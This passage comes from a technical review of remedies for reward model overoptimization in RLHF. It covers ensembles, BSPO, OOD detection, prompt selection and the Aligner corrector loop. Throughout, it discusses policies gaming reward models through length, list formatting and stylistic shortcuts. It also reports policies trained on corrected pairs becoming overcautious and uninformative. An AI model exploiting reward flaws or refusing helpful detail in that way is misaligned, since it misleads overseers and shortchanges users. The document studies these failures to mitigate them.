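The paper proves that BSPO converges to the supported policy that the reward model scores highest, but supported answers can still be overrated. In the earlier example where the reward model overscored 1% of its own training answers, BSPO would not stop the policy from writing those answers half the time. An answer can also be unusual as a whole, such as a summary that is far too long, even if every token is plausible after the ones before it. Developers also have to choose a probability cutoff, because a neural network never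 gives a token a probability of exactly zero, and a strict cutoff would forbid good answers whose wording is new.

### Discounting doubtful scores

Another way to limit the damage is to train several reward models and trust them less when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Here is how these work on three invented answers, with λ = 0.5:

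| Answer | True value | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

One model badly overrates B, so the mean ranks B above A, while the two conservative scores rank them correctly. No method helps with C, the worst answer, because all five models overrate it. Conservative scoring can also reject good answers. An excellent answer would lose to A under the minimum if one model scored it at 0.7.

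Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, optimizing the ensemble's mean score led to overoptimization, but optimizing the conservative scores showed none up to n = 12,500. The conservative scores also gave a final gold score up to about 75% higher than a single reward model did.

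PPO was harder to control. The conservative scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01, which didn't noticeably hurt performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty of 0.2, and the final policy was significantly worse. This is the clearest evidence that a better estimate of uncertainty lets the policy improve further before it has to stop. The tests covered only 3,000 PPO steps, so problems could have appeared in longer runs.

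### Errors that every reward model shares

Averaging works only on errors that differ between models. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, the variance of the average error over k models is

shared variance + (independent variance)/k.

When reward models share half their error variance, averaging five of them removes 40% of the total variance, and no number of models can remove more than 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for policies: as the number of models grows, training on an ensemble approaches the performance of training on the true reward if the models' errors average out, but not if the models share errors.

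Eisenstein and colleagues studied how similarly real reward models judge answers. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models in each group were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including on answers that models with different pretraining rated poorly.

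Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did better than ensembles that shared pretraining. When the largest models were used to pick summaries by best-of-n, the summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for one with separate pretraining. The judge was a larger model trained on the same preference data, so it may make the same errors it was supposed to detect. Evaluation with a judge not trained on that data showed more overoptimization after RLHF.

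Even the more diverse ensembles failed in some obvious ways. About 8% of the preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after RLHF about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models scored these changes higher, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about close calls but underestimate it on inputs far from the training data, where their members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

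It is still unclear how best to combine scores. Coste and colleagues got good results by taking the minimum, while Eisenstein and colleagues usually found it slightly worse than the alternatives. The minimum can also fail because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. If one model scores every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, the minimum will always come from that model, and the ensemble will act like a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero.

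Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving one shared language model several scoring layers and using the lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that works with an existing reward model, without an ensemble.

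*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into one model, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. Averaging works here because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are "linearly mode connected", meaning that the models on a straight line between them also perform well. Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a model that doesn't work.

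Weight averaging requires the shared pretraining that made ensembles less diverse in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. The merged model gives only one score, which can't be used to measure disagreement between the original models. Weight averaging can therefore smooth out differences between training runs, but it is unlikely to fix an error that comes from the pretrained model or the preference data. Wolf and colleagues found no significant gain from averaging weights across rounds of iterated RLHF with their smaller reward models.

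### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector could flag inputs that the reward model shouldn't judge, even when an ensemble's scores agree. But examples of unfamiliar inputs to train it on are hard to find. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues generate them with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). For a reward model, they add a small layer that uses its hidden state to estimate the probability that an input is out-of-distribution. The rest of the reward model doesn't change, so its scores stay the same.

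An energy score can be used without examples of unfamiliar inputs. It combines a classifier's outputs into a single number, which tends to be lower for familiar inputs because at least one class gets a high score. The method needs adapting for a reward model, which has only one output, because the usual formula would return that output with its sign reversed.

Abbas and colleagues compared the two approaches on classifiers for toxic and harmful text. The table shows how many unfamiliar inputs each method wrongly accepted when it was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

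| Classifier | Unfamiliar inputs | Energy score | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Mathematics problems | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity | Film reviews | 70.4% | 10.2% |
| Harm | Mathematics problems | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Harm | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 92.5% | 55.8% |
| Harm | Hate speech and discrimination | 92.9% | 66.4% |

With synthetic examples, the detector recognized a complete change of subject perfectly but missed more than half of the inputs that were only a different kind of harmful text. Detection therefore looks more promising for prompt shift, such as a math question given to a chat reward model, than for response shift, where answers gradually drift from familiar ones.

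Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, in *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, use an energy-based score to select doubtful cases for a trusted judge to label. They use the labels to improve both the policy and the reward model, and report better results on MT-Bench for the policy and on RewardBench for the reward model. This could sacrifice less improvement than a KL penalty, because the judge evaluates good unfamiliar answers that a KL penalty would automatically penalize.

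Sending flagged answers to a second judge can require many extra labels. Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage ran for about 800 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or about 819,000 answers in total. Even if every answer were familiar, a detector that accepted 95% of familiar answers would needlessly flag about 41,000. Few developers could send that many to people, so the second judge would usually have to be a stronger model, which may also be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

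### Choosing the prompts

Developers can prevent most prompt shift by choosing prompts similar to those used to train the reward model. Out-of-distribution prompts often destabilized RLHF or even made it collapse, so the Nemotron-Cascade team drew their RLHF prompts from the same 82,000-pair preference dataset they had used to train the reward model.

They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, whose answers later training stages could check with programs. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered performance by 2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop is less than one problem and is suggestive at most.

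Leaving these subjects out of RLHF hurt performance surprisingly little. The 8-billion-parameter policy still improved from 72.8% to 75.0% on AIME 2025 and from 56.7% to 67.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. The researchers credit RLHF with making the policy's reasoning less repetitive and wordy. The result depends on skills carrying over between subjects, which may not happen for every task that developers exclude.

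But familiar prompts didn't guarantee good rewards. The same policy's score on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions such as word limits, fell from 70.8% to 50.1%. The researchers attribute the drop to the overlap between IFEval's prompts and those used for RLHF, and to a reward model that gave more weight to qualities people like than to strict obedience. For the models that always reason before answering, they later used a program to check each answer against its instructions. Answers that failed got a reward of zero, and the reward model's score counted only for those that passed. The 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score was 56.2% after RLHF and 81.9% after the final training stage.

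Nemotron-Cascade also kept some unfamiliar text away from the reward model by giving it the final answer without the reasoning. If the policy reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning, the reward model received the unfinished text and usually scored it low, because its training data contained nothing similar. This OOD error happened to be useful because it trained the policy to be concise.

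The researchers also found that their 72-billion-parameter reward model handled the policy's unfamiliar answers better than smaller ones did. Using it instead of a 7-billion-parameter model raised the policy's AIME 2025 accuracy by about 3%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model that reasons about two answers before scoring and ranking them. It compares every pair of answers to a prompt, which means 28 comparisons for eight answers, so the extra reliability takes a lot of compute.

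### What each remedy gives up

A KL penalty has little effect on prompt shift because it compares the policy with the reference policy on the same prompt. At the start of training the two are identical, so the KL divergence is zero even if the reward model's training data contained nothing like the prompt. BSPO has a different problem because, as Dai and colleagues note, the reward model may be unable to reliably judge any answer to an unfamiliar prompt.

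| Remedy | Prompt shift | Response shift | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Hardly helps | Limits it | Better answers far from the reference policy |
| BSPO | Unresolved | Prevents unsupported wording | Good answers with new wording |
| Conservative ensemble | Helps if the models disagree | Helps if the models disagree | Good answers that the models disagree about |
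| OOD detection with a second judge | Good at large changes of subject | Likely to miss gradual drift | Little improvement, but many extra judgments |
| Restricted prompts | Prevents most of it | Doesn't help | Direct practice on excluded tasks |

No experiment has measured all these drawbacks on the same policy. The remedies can work together, because the worst-case bound of Tang and colleagues multiplies the effects of prompt shift and response shift. In the earlier example, a prompt factor of 1.63 and a response factor of 5.03 allowed an average error of up to 0.65. Matching the prompts to the reward model's training data would lower that limit to 0.40 without restricting the policy's answers. Lowering it further would require a smaller response factor or a more accurate reward model.

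## How does a corrector produce training data, and what has it been shown to do?

A corrector rewrites the policy's current answers and pairs each rewrite with its original as new preference data. The preference data can therefore stay up to date as the policy's answers change. Ji and colleagues built a corrector called Aligner and have good evidence that its rewrites usually improve on the originals, but much weaker evidence that training on them prevents reward model collapse. In one of their experiments, three of the four policies trained on corrected pairs with RLHF or DPO became less helpful.

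### Learning to rewrite

Aligner learns from triples of a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions from public sources and had eight open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families answer them. GPT-4 then wrote about 56% of the corrections, human annotators 35%, and Llama 2 70B Chat the rest. After filtering, about 50,000 triples remained.

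GPT-4's instructions were to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, add no new information, and leave harmless answers unchanged. The annotators first wrote a harmless version of the answer, then used it to write a final correction that was also helpful.

With μ for the corrector, the loss on one triple is

loss = −log μ(y_c | x, y_o).

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the input contains the original answer as well as the question. The justification considers the policy and corrector as one system. The system can reach y_c by several routes, because the corrector might turn many different first answers into it. Its total probability of producing y_c is therefore at least as high as the probability of the single route through y_o:

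P(y_c | x) ≥ μ(y_c | x, y_o) · π(y_o | x).

Suppose the policy generates y_o with probability 0.1 and the corrector turns it into y_c with probability 0.5. The system then produces y_c at least 5% of the time. Raising the corrector's probability to 0.8 raises this minimum to 8% without changing the policy. Training the corrector makes the system more likely to give the answers in the dataset, but the inequality doesn't imply that those answers are good or that the corrector will improve answers outside its training data.

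Before this training, Aligner learns to copy in a warm-up where the target is the original answer. This gives the corrector a safe default when an answer needs no changes. Ji and colleagues used between 2% and 50% of the training data for the warm-up and found that it improved the final corrector, though the best share was hard to determine. They say the corrector only has to learn the difference between a worse answer and a better one, which is easier than learning to answer the question, so a small model can correct a much larger one.

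A trained corrector needs only the text of an answer, so it also works on models whose weights are private. The researchers trained versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each one, without further training, to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

### How good are the rewrites?

GPT-4 compared each rewrite with the original, and annotators then checked its judgments. The results are net win rates, meaning wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat with Aligner beat the larger Llama 2 13B Chat on 354 prompts, lost on 290 and tied on 55, for a net win rate of 9.2%. These are the averages over all 11 models for the 7-billion-parameter corrector:

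| Test | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| E-Dialogue (replies to emotional messages) | 82.5% | – |
| DialogSum (summaries of conversations) | 55.2% | – |
| BeaverTails (safety prompts) | 27.6% | 21.2% |
| HarmfulQA (harmful questions) | 16.1% | 26.4% |

The abstract gives the average gain in helpfulness as 68.9%, while the main text gives 21.9%. The first figure averages the top two rows and the second averages the bottom two. The lower figure is the relevant one for the data loop, because the experiments with it used safety data. (The published abstract also gives the harmlessness gain as 22.8%, but the table works out to 23.8%, as in the main text.)

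GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections and also judged the results, so it might have favored its own style. A double-blind human evaluation of the 2-billion-parameter corrector reduces this concern. On Alpaca-7B's answers, human judges gave the rewrites a net win rate of 23.5% for helpfulness and 62.2% for harmlessness, close to the 22.6% and 65.3% from GPT-4's judgments.

A corrector can meet unfamiliar answers just as a reward model can. The training triples contained answers from six of the 11 models but not from the other five, so the published results allow a rough check. Averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, the 7-billion-parameter corrector's net win rates were:

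| Models corrected | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Six whose answers were in the training data | 22.6% | 29.7% |
| Five whose answers were not | 21.0% | 16.7% |

Claude 2 accounts for much of the helpfulness gain, which looks almost unaffected when it is included. Without it, the average for unfamiliar models falls to about 10%. The smaller harmlessness gain is hard to interpret because several of these models had already been through safety training, so their answers had less to fix. The corrector still helped on average with answers from unfamiliar models, though probably less than with answers from familiar ones.

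Ji and colleagues also applied the corrector to code, mathematics and general knowledge, which are far from its safety data. It raised average results in all three areas, by 2.9% on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 5.8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. They attribute this to the corrector's tendency to copy answers, which keeps it from making risky changes to unfamiliar ones.

### From a rewrite to a preference pair

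Developers can use a corrector directly by passing every answer through it before a user sees it. Ji and colleagues compared this with training Alpaca-7B by RLHF or DPO. The corrected answers had higher net win rates on all four datasets, with a helpfulness advantage of 9% to 25% over RLHF and 6% to 49% over DPO. But a second model must then run for every answer, which adds cost and delay. Training the policy on the corrected answers removes this second step, and is also how a corrector might help a reward model.

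The loop works like this:

1. Train a corrector on a preference dataset.
2. Have the current policy answer a set of prompts.
3. Have the corrector rewrite each answer.
4. Label every rewrite as better than its original, and train the policy on these pairs with RLHF or DPO.
5. Repeat with the new policy, using a corrector trained on the next round's preference dataset.

One published example shows what such a pair might look like. A parent complains of catching their daughter watching YouTube on her tablet after forbidding it. Alpaca-7B's response is to take away the tablet as punishment. Aligner's rewrite acknowledges the parent's anger, then suggests talking to the daughter about the rules and letting her earn the tablet back through responsible behavior.

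In the loop, the rewrite becomes the preferred response y⁺ and the original becomes the rejected response y⁻. If the reward model scores the original 1.0 and the rewrite 0.4, the Bradley-Terry loss is about 1.04. If training then changes the original's score to 0.6 and the rewrite's to 1.4, the loss falls to 0.37. The reward model may have learned that sympathy and a constructive plan are better than a bare instruction to punish. But the rewrite is 95 words long and the original only 13, so the model may instead have learned to score long answers higher.

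Ji and colleagues argue that such pairs are closer to the policy's own answers than those in an existing preference dataset, and that this mitigates reward model collapse. The premise is reasonable, since Lin and colleagues also trace the OOD problem in RLHF mainly to training the reward model on a static dataset.

The original answer in each corrected pair is on-policy, because the policy has just written it. The rewrite comes from another model, but it starts from the policy's answer and may keep much of it. The rewrites might also give the reward model early examples of what the policy will write next, since training pushes the policy toward them. But PPO pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, which could be something neither the policy nor the corrector has written before.

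Corrected pairs also don't directly teach the reward model which of two policy answers people prefer, because each pair contains one answer from the policy and one from the corrector, and the corrector's is always labeled as the better one. During PPO, the reward model has to distinguish the policy's good answers from its bad ones.

The loop moves part of the OOD problem to the corrector rather than removing it. In the multi-round experiment, each corrector learned from a fixed preference dataset and then rewrote answers from a policy that had changed. This may still be worthwhile, because a corrector with low confidence can copy an answer unchanged, while a reward model has to give it some score.

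### Three rounds on Alpaca2-7B

Ji and colleagues tested the loop on Alpaca2-7B, a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on instructions. The preference data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and safety collected over three rounds. For the baselines, they trained the policy directly on each round's data, using PPO or DPO. For the loop, they trained a corrector on each round's data, had it rewrite the policy's answers, and trained the policy on the corrected pairs.

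In the reported experiments, the loop made the policy safer and increased its helpfulness in every round, while the baselines became more helpful but remained unsafe. The result is encouraging, particularly because both approaches used the same human preference data. The loop as tested still needed human labels, since each new corrector required a round of them.

The size of the effect is unclear because Ji and colleagues plot helpfulness against harmlessness without printing the values or naming the evaluator. The axes run from about −4 to 3 for helpfulness and −10 to 8 for harmlessness, which looks more like scores from learned models than win rates. If so, the evaluator might itself have been unreliable on the later policies' answers.

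The number of rounds is also uncertain. In a June 2024 version of the paper, Ji and colleagues label three rounds each for PPO and DPO, but only two for each policy trained with corrected pairs, plus a point called "Pure Aligner". The legend in the published plot shows three rounds. If the earlier labels are complete, the steady rise in helpfulness is based on two trained policies per method.

### What the baseline leaves out

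A larger problem is that the baseline's preference data came from a different model than the policy being trained. Ji and colleagues describe the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as coming solely from Alpaca-7B, but the policy they trained was Alpaca2-7B. Unlike in iterated RLHF, the baseline's second and third rounds therefore didn't use comparisons of answers from the previous round's policy.

Unlike the baseline, the loop uses the current policy's answers and replaces a judged comparison with a rewrite. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers could sample two answers from the current policy, have people or a trusted model pick the better one, and train on those pairs. If this worked as well as the loop, the benefit would come from on-policy data and not from the corrector. Ji and colleagues didn't include this test.

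The closest example is *Safe RLHF* (2023), which Ji and colleagues cite as the source of the three-round data. That project trained a series of models called Beaver, starting from Alpaca-7B, and collected new preferences in each of three rounds. By the third round, the share of harmful answers on its evaluation set had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human evaluators rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

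Repeated RLHF with fresh preferences can therefore improve both helpfulness and safety without a corrector. *Safe RLHF* isn't a clean control for the Alpaca2-7B experiment, though, because it started from a different policy and used separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Those differences may explain its safety gains better than the fresh data does. Ji and colleagues don't specify which preference labels their baselines used. If the baselines learned only from helpfulness judgments, their failure to become safer would be expected and wouldn't be evidence of reward model collapse.

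*Safe RLHF* also reports the test accuracy of its reward and cost models in each round. Ji and colleagues don't report these figures for their multi-round experiment. A direct test would train one reward model on the existing dataset and another on corrected pairs, then check both against human judgments of the current policy's answers.

The DPO results make the collapse explanation even harder to establish. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model to score the policy's new answers, so there is no such model to fail on them. Corrected pairs still improved the DPO policy, presumably because they were better training data. Better training data could also explain some or all of the improvement with PPO.

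### When the rewrite isn't better

The loop labels every rewrite as the better answer, and Ji and colleagues describe no step for checking these labels. Their evaluations show that the labels are often wrong. On BeaverTails, the 7-billion-parameter corrector's rewrites of Alpaca-7B's answers had a net win rate of 34.9% for helpfulness. Even with no ties, at least 33% of the rewrites were no more helpful than the originals. On HarmfulQA, the net win rate for rewrites of Llama 2 70B Chat's answers was −6.6%, so at least 53% were no more helpful.

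One published example shows how this can happen. A user is proud of building a shelf from odd parts, and Llama 2 70B Chat congratulates the user and offers to help make the shelf stable. The 13-billion-parameter Aligner keeps most of this response but adds a long, rambling sentence about supporting people who don't know how to achieve their goals. The loop would label the Aligner's version as better.

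Human preference labels are noisy too, but much of that noise goes in both directions and partly cancels out over many pairs. The loop's errors always favor the corrector's version. If the corrector tends to add needless warnings, the loop labels each one as an improvement, and more data won't correct the mistake.

This regularity also gives the reward model a shortcut. Suppose the corrector always includes some phrase that the policy never uses. A reward model that gives 4 points for the phrase and ignores everything else has a loss of only 0.018 on each pair. It would also rank every held-out corrected pair correctly, so it would get a perfect score on an ordinary accuracy test. But it would do no better than chance at ranking two answers by the policy, because neither contains the phrase.

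No experiment has shown that a reward model trained on Aligner's pairs learns the corrector's style in this way. The published lengths do show that one possible cue exists for some policies:

| Model corrected | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 26 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 128 |
| Alpaca-7B | 67 | 66 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 286 | 210 |

Aligner lengthens short answers and shortens long ones. Pairs made from Claude 2's answers could teach a reward model to prefer longer answers, while pairs made from Llama 2 70B Chat's could teach it to prefer shorter ones. The average length of Alpaca-7B's answers barely changes, so length alone is unlikely to be a strong shortcut there. Ji and colleagues present these lengths to show that longer answers don't explain GPT-4's verdicts, which is a fair conclusion for most of the models.

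### Training on corrected pairs can reduce helpfulness

In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Aligner rewrite answers by Alpaca-7B, then used the results to train the policy in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the rewrites, while RLHF and DPO used each rewrite and its original as a preference pair. The table shows net win rates against the policy before this training, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

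| Policy | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Imitation | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Imitation | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |

All six policies became much safer. But a helpfulness result of −38.9% means that, assuming no ties, the trained policy lost about 69% of comparisons with the model it started from. Imitating the same rewrites made Alpaca-7B more helpful, so at least part of the problem came from training the policy on the contrast between rewrite and original.

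Ji and colleagues observe that the RLHF and DPO policies tended to give cautious answers with little information. They suggest that learning a reward and then optimizing it adds noise and loses information. A shortcut could also explain the results. If the rewrites of answers to harmful questions are mostly more cautious, a preference learner can lower its loss by rewarding caution, and optimization then produces more caution than any rewrite contained. The PPO baselines used a KL coefficient of only 0.02, so an undeserved 0.1 points of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 150 in the ideal KL-penalized policy. Nobody has tested this explanation on these reward models, and it can't be specific to them, because DPO, which trains no separate reward model, lost even more helpfulness.

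The results for the two policies also fit poorly with the argument about on-policy data. Alpaca-7B wrote the original answers, so the pairs were on-policy for Alpaca-7B but not for Alpaca2-13B. Yet RLHF made Alpaca-7B much less helpful and Alpaca2-13B more helpful. Including the policy's own answers in the pairs therefore isn't enough to prevent a loss of helpfulness. This doesn't refute the argument, because the policies also differ in size and in the model they came from. Ji and colleagues don't explain why helpfulness rose in the multi-round experiment but usually fell in this one.

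### Keeping the corrector useful

As the policy improves, the corrector can improve its answers less. If the corrector copies an answer exactly, both answers in the pair always get the same score, and the reward model learns nothing from them. If it changes only the wording, the reward model learns to prefer the corrector's wording. The loop can therefore improve the policy only while the corrector can still recognize and fix the policy's faults, unless new preference data also improves the corrector.

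Research on models that correct their own answers suggests that unfamiliar inputs and excessive copying are both risks for a corrector. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that supervised training for self-correction suffers from distribution shift and from "behavior collapse", in which the model hardly changes its first answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts also led to behavior collapse.

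The method proposed there, SCoRe, first trains the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. It then trains both attempts together, with extra reward when the second improves on the first. Aligner differs because it is a separate model, and its copying warm-up helped in Ji and colleagues' tests. But Aligner also learns by supervised training on fixed data, so distribution shift is a plausible problem once the policy has changed over several rounds. The results on 11 models don't show whether this happens, since none of those models had trained on Aligner's rewrites.

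Ji and colleagues found a direction in the corrector's activations that separates copying from correcting, which may offer a way to control how much the corrector edits an answer. Adding more or less of this direction changed the amount of editing almost linearly. Smaller edits would keep the pairs closer to the policy's own answers and add less of the corrector's style, but they might also miss serious faults. Ji and colleagues didn't try this in the data loop.

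Another common worry is that repeated training on model-written text narrows what a model can produce. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, evidence from leading models suggests that developers can use synthetic data at scale without the catastrophic decline that the strongest versions of this argument predict. Academic studies find that synthetic preference data performs about as well as human preference data, but the leading laboratories still treat the human data as a competitive advantage.

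No one appears to have independently replicated the multi-round experiment. The original Aligner corrects an answer only after it is complete, whereas its most direct successor, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects one sentence at a time. The policy writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the policy continues from the corrected text. An early mistake therefore doesn't shape the rest of the answer, and the policy does more of the work itself, so the method relies less on the corrector's ability.

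Stream Aligner learns from sentence-level preferences and corrects the policy's answer as it is generated. The same design could in principle produce preference pairs that share an opening and differ in one sentence. A reward model would then have fewer differences in length and style to exploit, but the corrector would still write the replacement sentences, and a judge would still need to confirm that they were better.

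## How does corrected data compare with the other remedies?

Nobody has compared corrected pairs with all the other remedies on the same policy. Several experiments have compared corrected pairs with preference pairs made in other ways, and the corrected pairs usually do slightly better. But most of these experiments trained a policy but no reward model, and the main exception didn't test its reward models on answers from a policy trained against them.

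### Reward models trained on rewrites

In that exception, *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on rewrites and on three other kinds of synthetic pair. To make a rewrite, Google's PaLM 2-L first answered a prompt. It was then told whether to make the answer better or worse, and rewrote it using a list of qualities such as accuracy and coverage. The table shows how often a small reward model, built on Gemini-Nano-1, ranked held-out pairs correctly.

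| Training pairs | Long answers to questions | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, judged by a language model | 56.3% | 62.9% | 68.8% |
| Best and worst of a pool of answers | 59.4% | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| Two answers written to opposite instructions | 60.2% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| An answer and its rewrite | 61.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| The original preference data | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |

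Across this reward model and two others, rewrites beat judged answers in all nine comparisons, by 4.4 points on average. They beat answers written to opposite instructions by only 0.4 points on average. The opposite-instruction method also sets the label before the answers are written, but it involves no rewriting. Most of the gain over judged answers may therefore come from cleaner labels rather than from rewriting.

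Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off between sampling and rewriting answers. Two answers sampled from the same model follow the distribution that the reward model will score, but the judge mislabels some of them. Rewritten answers have more reliable labels but follow that distribution less closely. Rewriting is worthwhile when the shift in distribution is small compared with the gain in label reliability.

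PaLM 2-L made some answers in these pairs worse, so its rewriting style appeared in both the preferred and rejected answers, whereas Aligner's rewrites are always preferred. Good results from rewriting answers in both directions don't show that rewriting them only to improve them works equally well. Shen and colleagues also tested their reward models only on fixed datasets and on choosing among nine answers from an unchanged policy, so they did not measure accuracy as a policy drifts.

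### Revisions against judged answers

The Aligner experiments lacked a comparison with judged answers from the current policy. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, included one, though they trained only policies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 32,000 prompts, and built four datasets:

- **Revisions:** GPT-4-turbo minimally revises the policy's answer, and the revision wins.
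- **On-policy judged pairs:** GPT-4-turbo picks the better of two answers by the policy.
- **Off-policy judged pairs:** The answers come from other models, with the labels already in UltraFeedback.
- **Fresh answers:** GPT-4-turbo answers the prompt without seeing the policy's answer, and its answer wins.

They trained on each dataset with DPO and with several alternatives, including a new method called APO-zero. With r⁺ and r⁻ for DPO's implicit rewards of the winning and losing answers, its loss is

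σ(r⁻) − σ(r⁺).

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the winning and losing answers. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore give the same loss as rewards of −1 and −2, even though in the second case the policy has become less likely to write the winning answer. APO-zero gives these cases losses of −0.23 and −0.15, so it favours the first. This matters for revisions because a stronger model wrote the winning answers, and the policy should become more likely to write them.

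The next table shows the average change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, in percentage points, over 18 checkpoints. MixEval-Hard is a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, and it has two versions with different questions.

| Pairs | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| On-policy judged | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
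| Off-policy judged | −0.7 | +2.9 | −2.0 | +1.3 |
| Fresh answers | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |

With DPO, revisions were no better than on-policy judged pairs. With APO-zero they were clearly better, but on-policy pairs had their best average result with another variant, APO-down. When each dataset is trained with its best method, revisions lead by 1.3 points on both versions of the benchmark, which is about as large as the variation between checkpoints. On AlpacaEval 2, on-policy judged pairs gave the best result, a gain of 7.6 points against 5.1 for revisions trained with APO-zero. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points is optimistic because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by score on the test itself.

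Preference pairs can hurt the policy even when a strong model writes the winning answers. GPT-4-turbo wrote the winning answers in both the first and last rows, yet the fresh answers made the policy much worse. Imitating the fresh answers alone improved accuracy by 0.5 and 2.7 points, so the answers themselves weren't bad. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the two answers in a pair should differ in as few irrelevant ways as possible.

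Their measurements suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Winning and losing answers shared 43% of their tokens in the revisions, 39% in the on-policy pairs, 24% in the fresh-answer pairs and 18% in the off-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs were the least alike, yet they did far less damage than the fresh answers. GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer always won, so its style predicted every label, whereas no single model wrote all the winners in the off-policy pairs. A shortcut based on the author's style would fit these results and the loss of helpfulness after training on Aligner's pairs, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test for one.

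### Edits by people

Human edits avoid the style of any particular language model. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write feedback on answers from many models, and had other annotators edit 14,461 of the answers to follow it. The researchers then trained one model to give feedback and another to edit.

After supervised training, the editing model left about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. To fix this, the researchers trained a reward model on 3,274 good edits, each paired with a bad edit and with the unedited answer. In half of these pairs, people had edited both answers, so human editing alone didn't distinguish the better one. Reinforcement learning against this reward model stopped the editing model from returning answers unchanged. Because the reward model scores edits and not answers in general, this result doesn't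 show how corrected pairs would work in ordinary RLHF.

Feedback appears to matter most for hard requests. On Arena-Hard, the original answers scored 85.0, answers edited with feedback scored 86.4, and answers edited without it scored 84.5. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1.5 points either way, so these differences could be noise. On AlpacaEval 2, which has easier prompts, editing without feedback raised the score from 57.6 to 67.4. Training a policy on corrections from a model like Aligner, which also edits without feedback, may therefore help less on difficult prompts.

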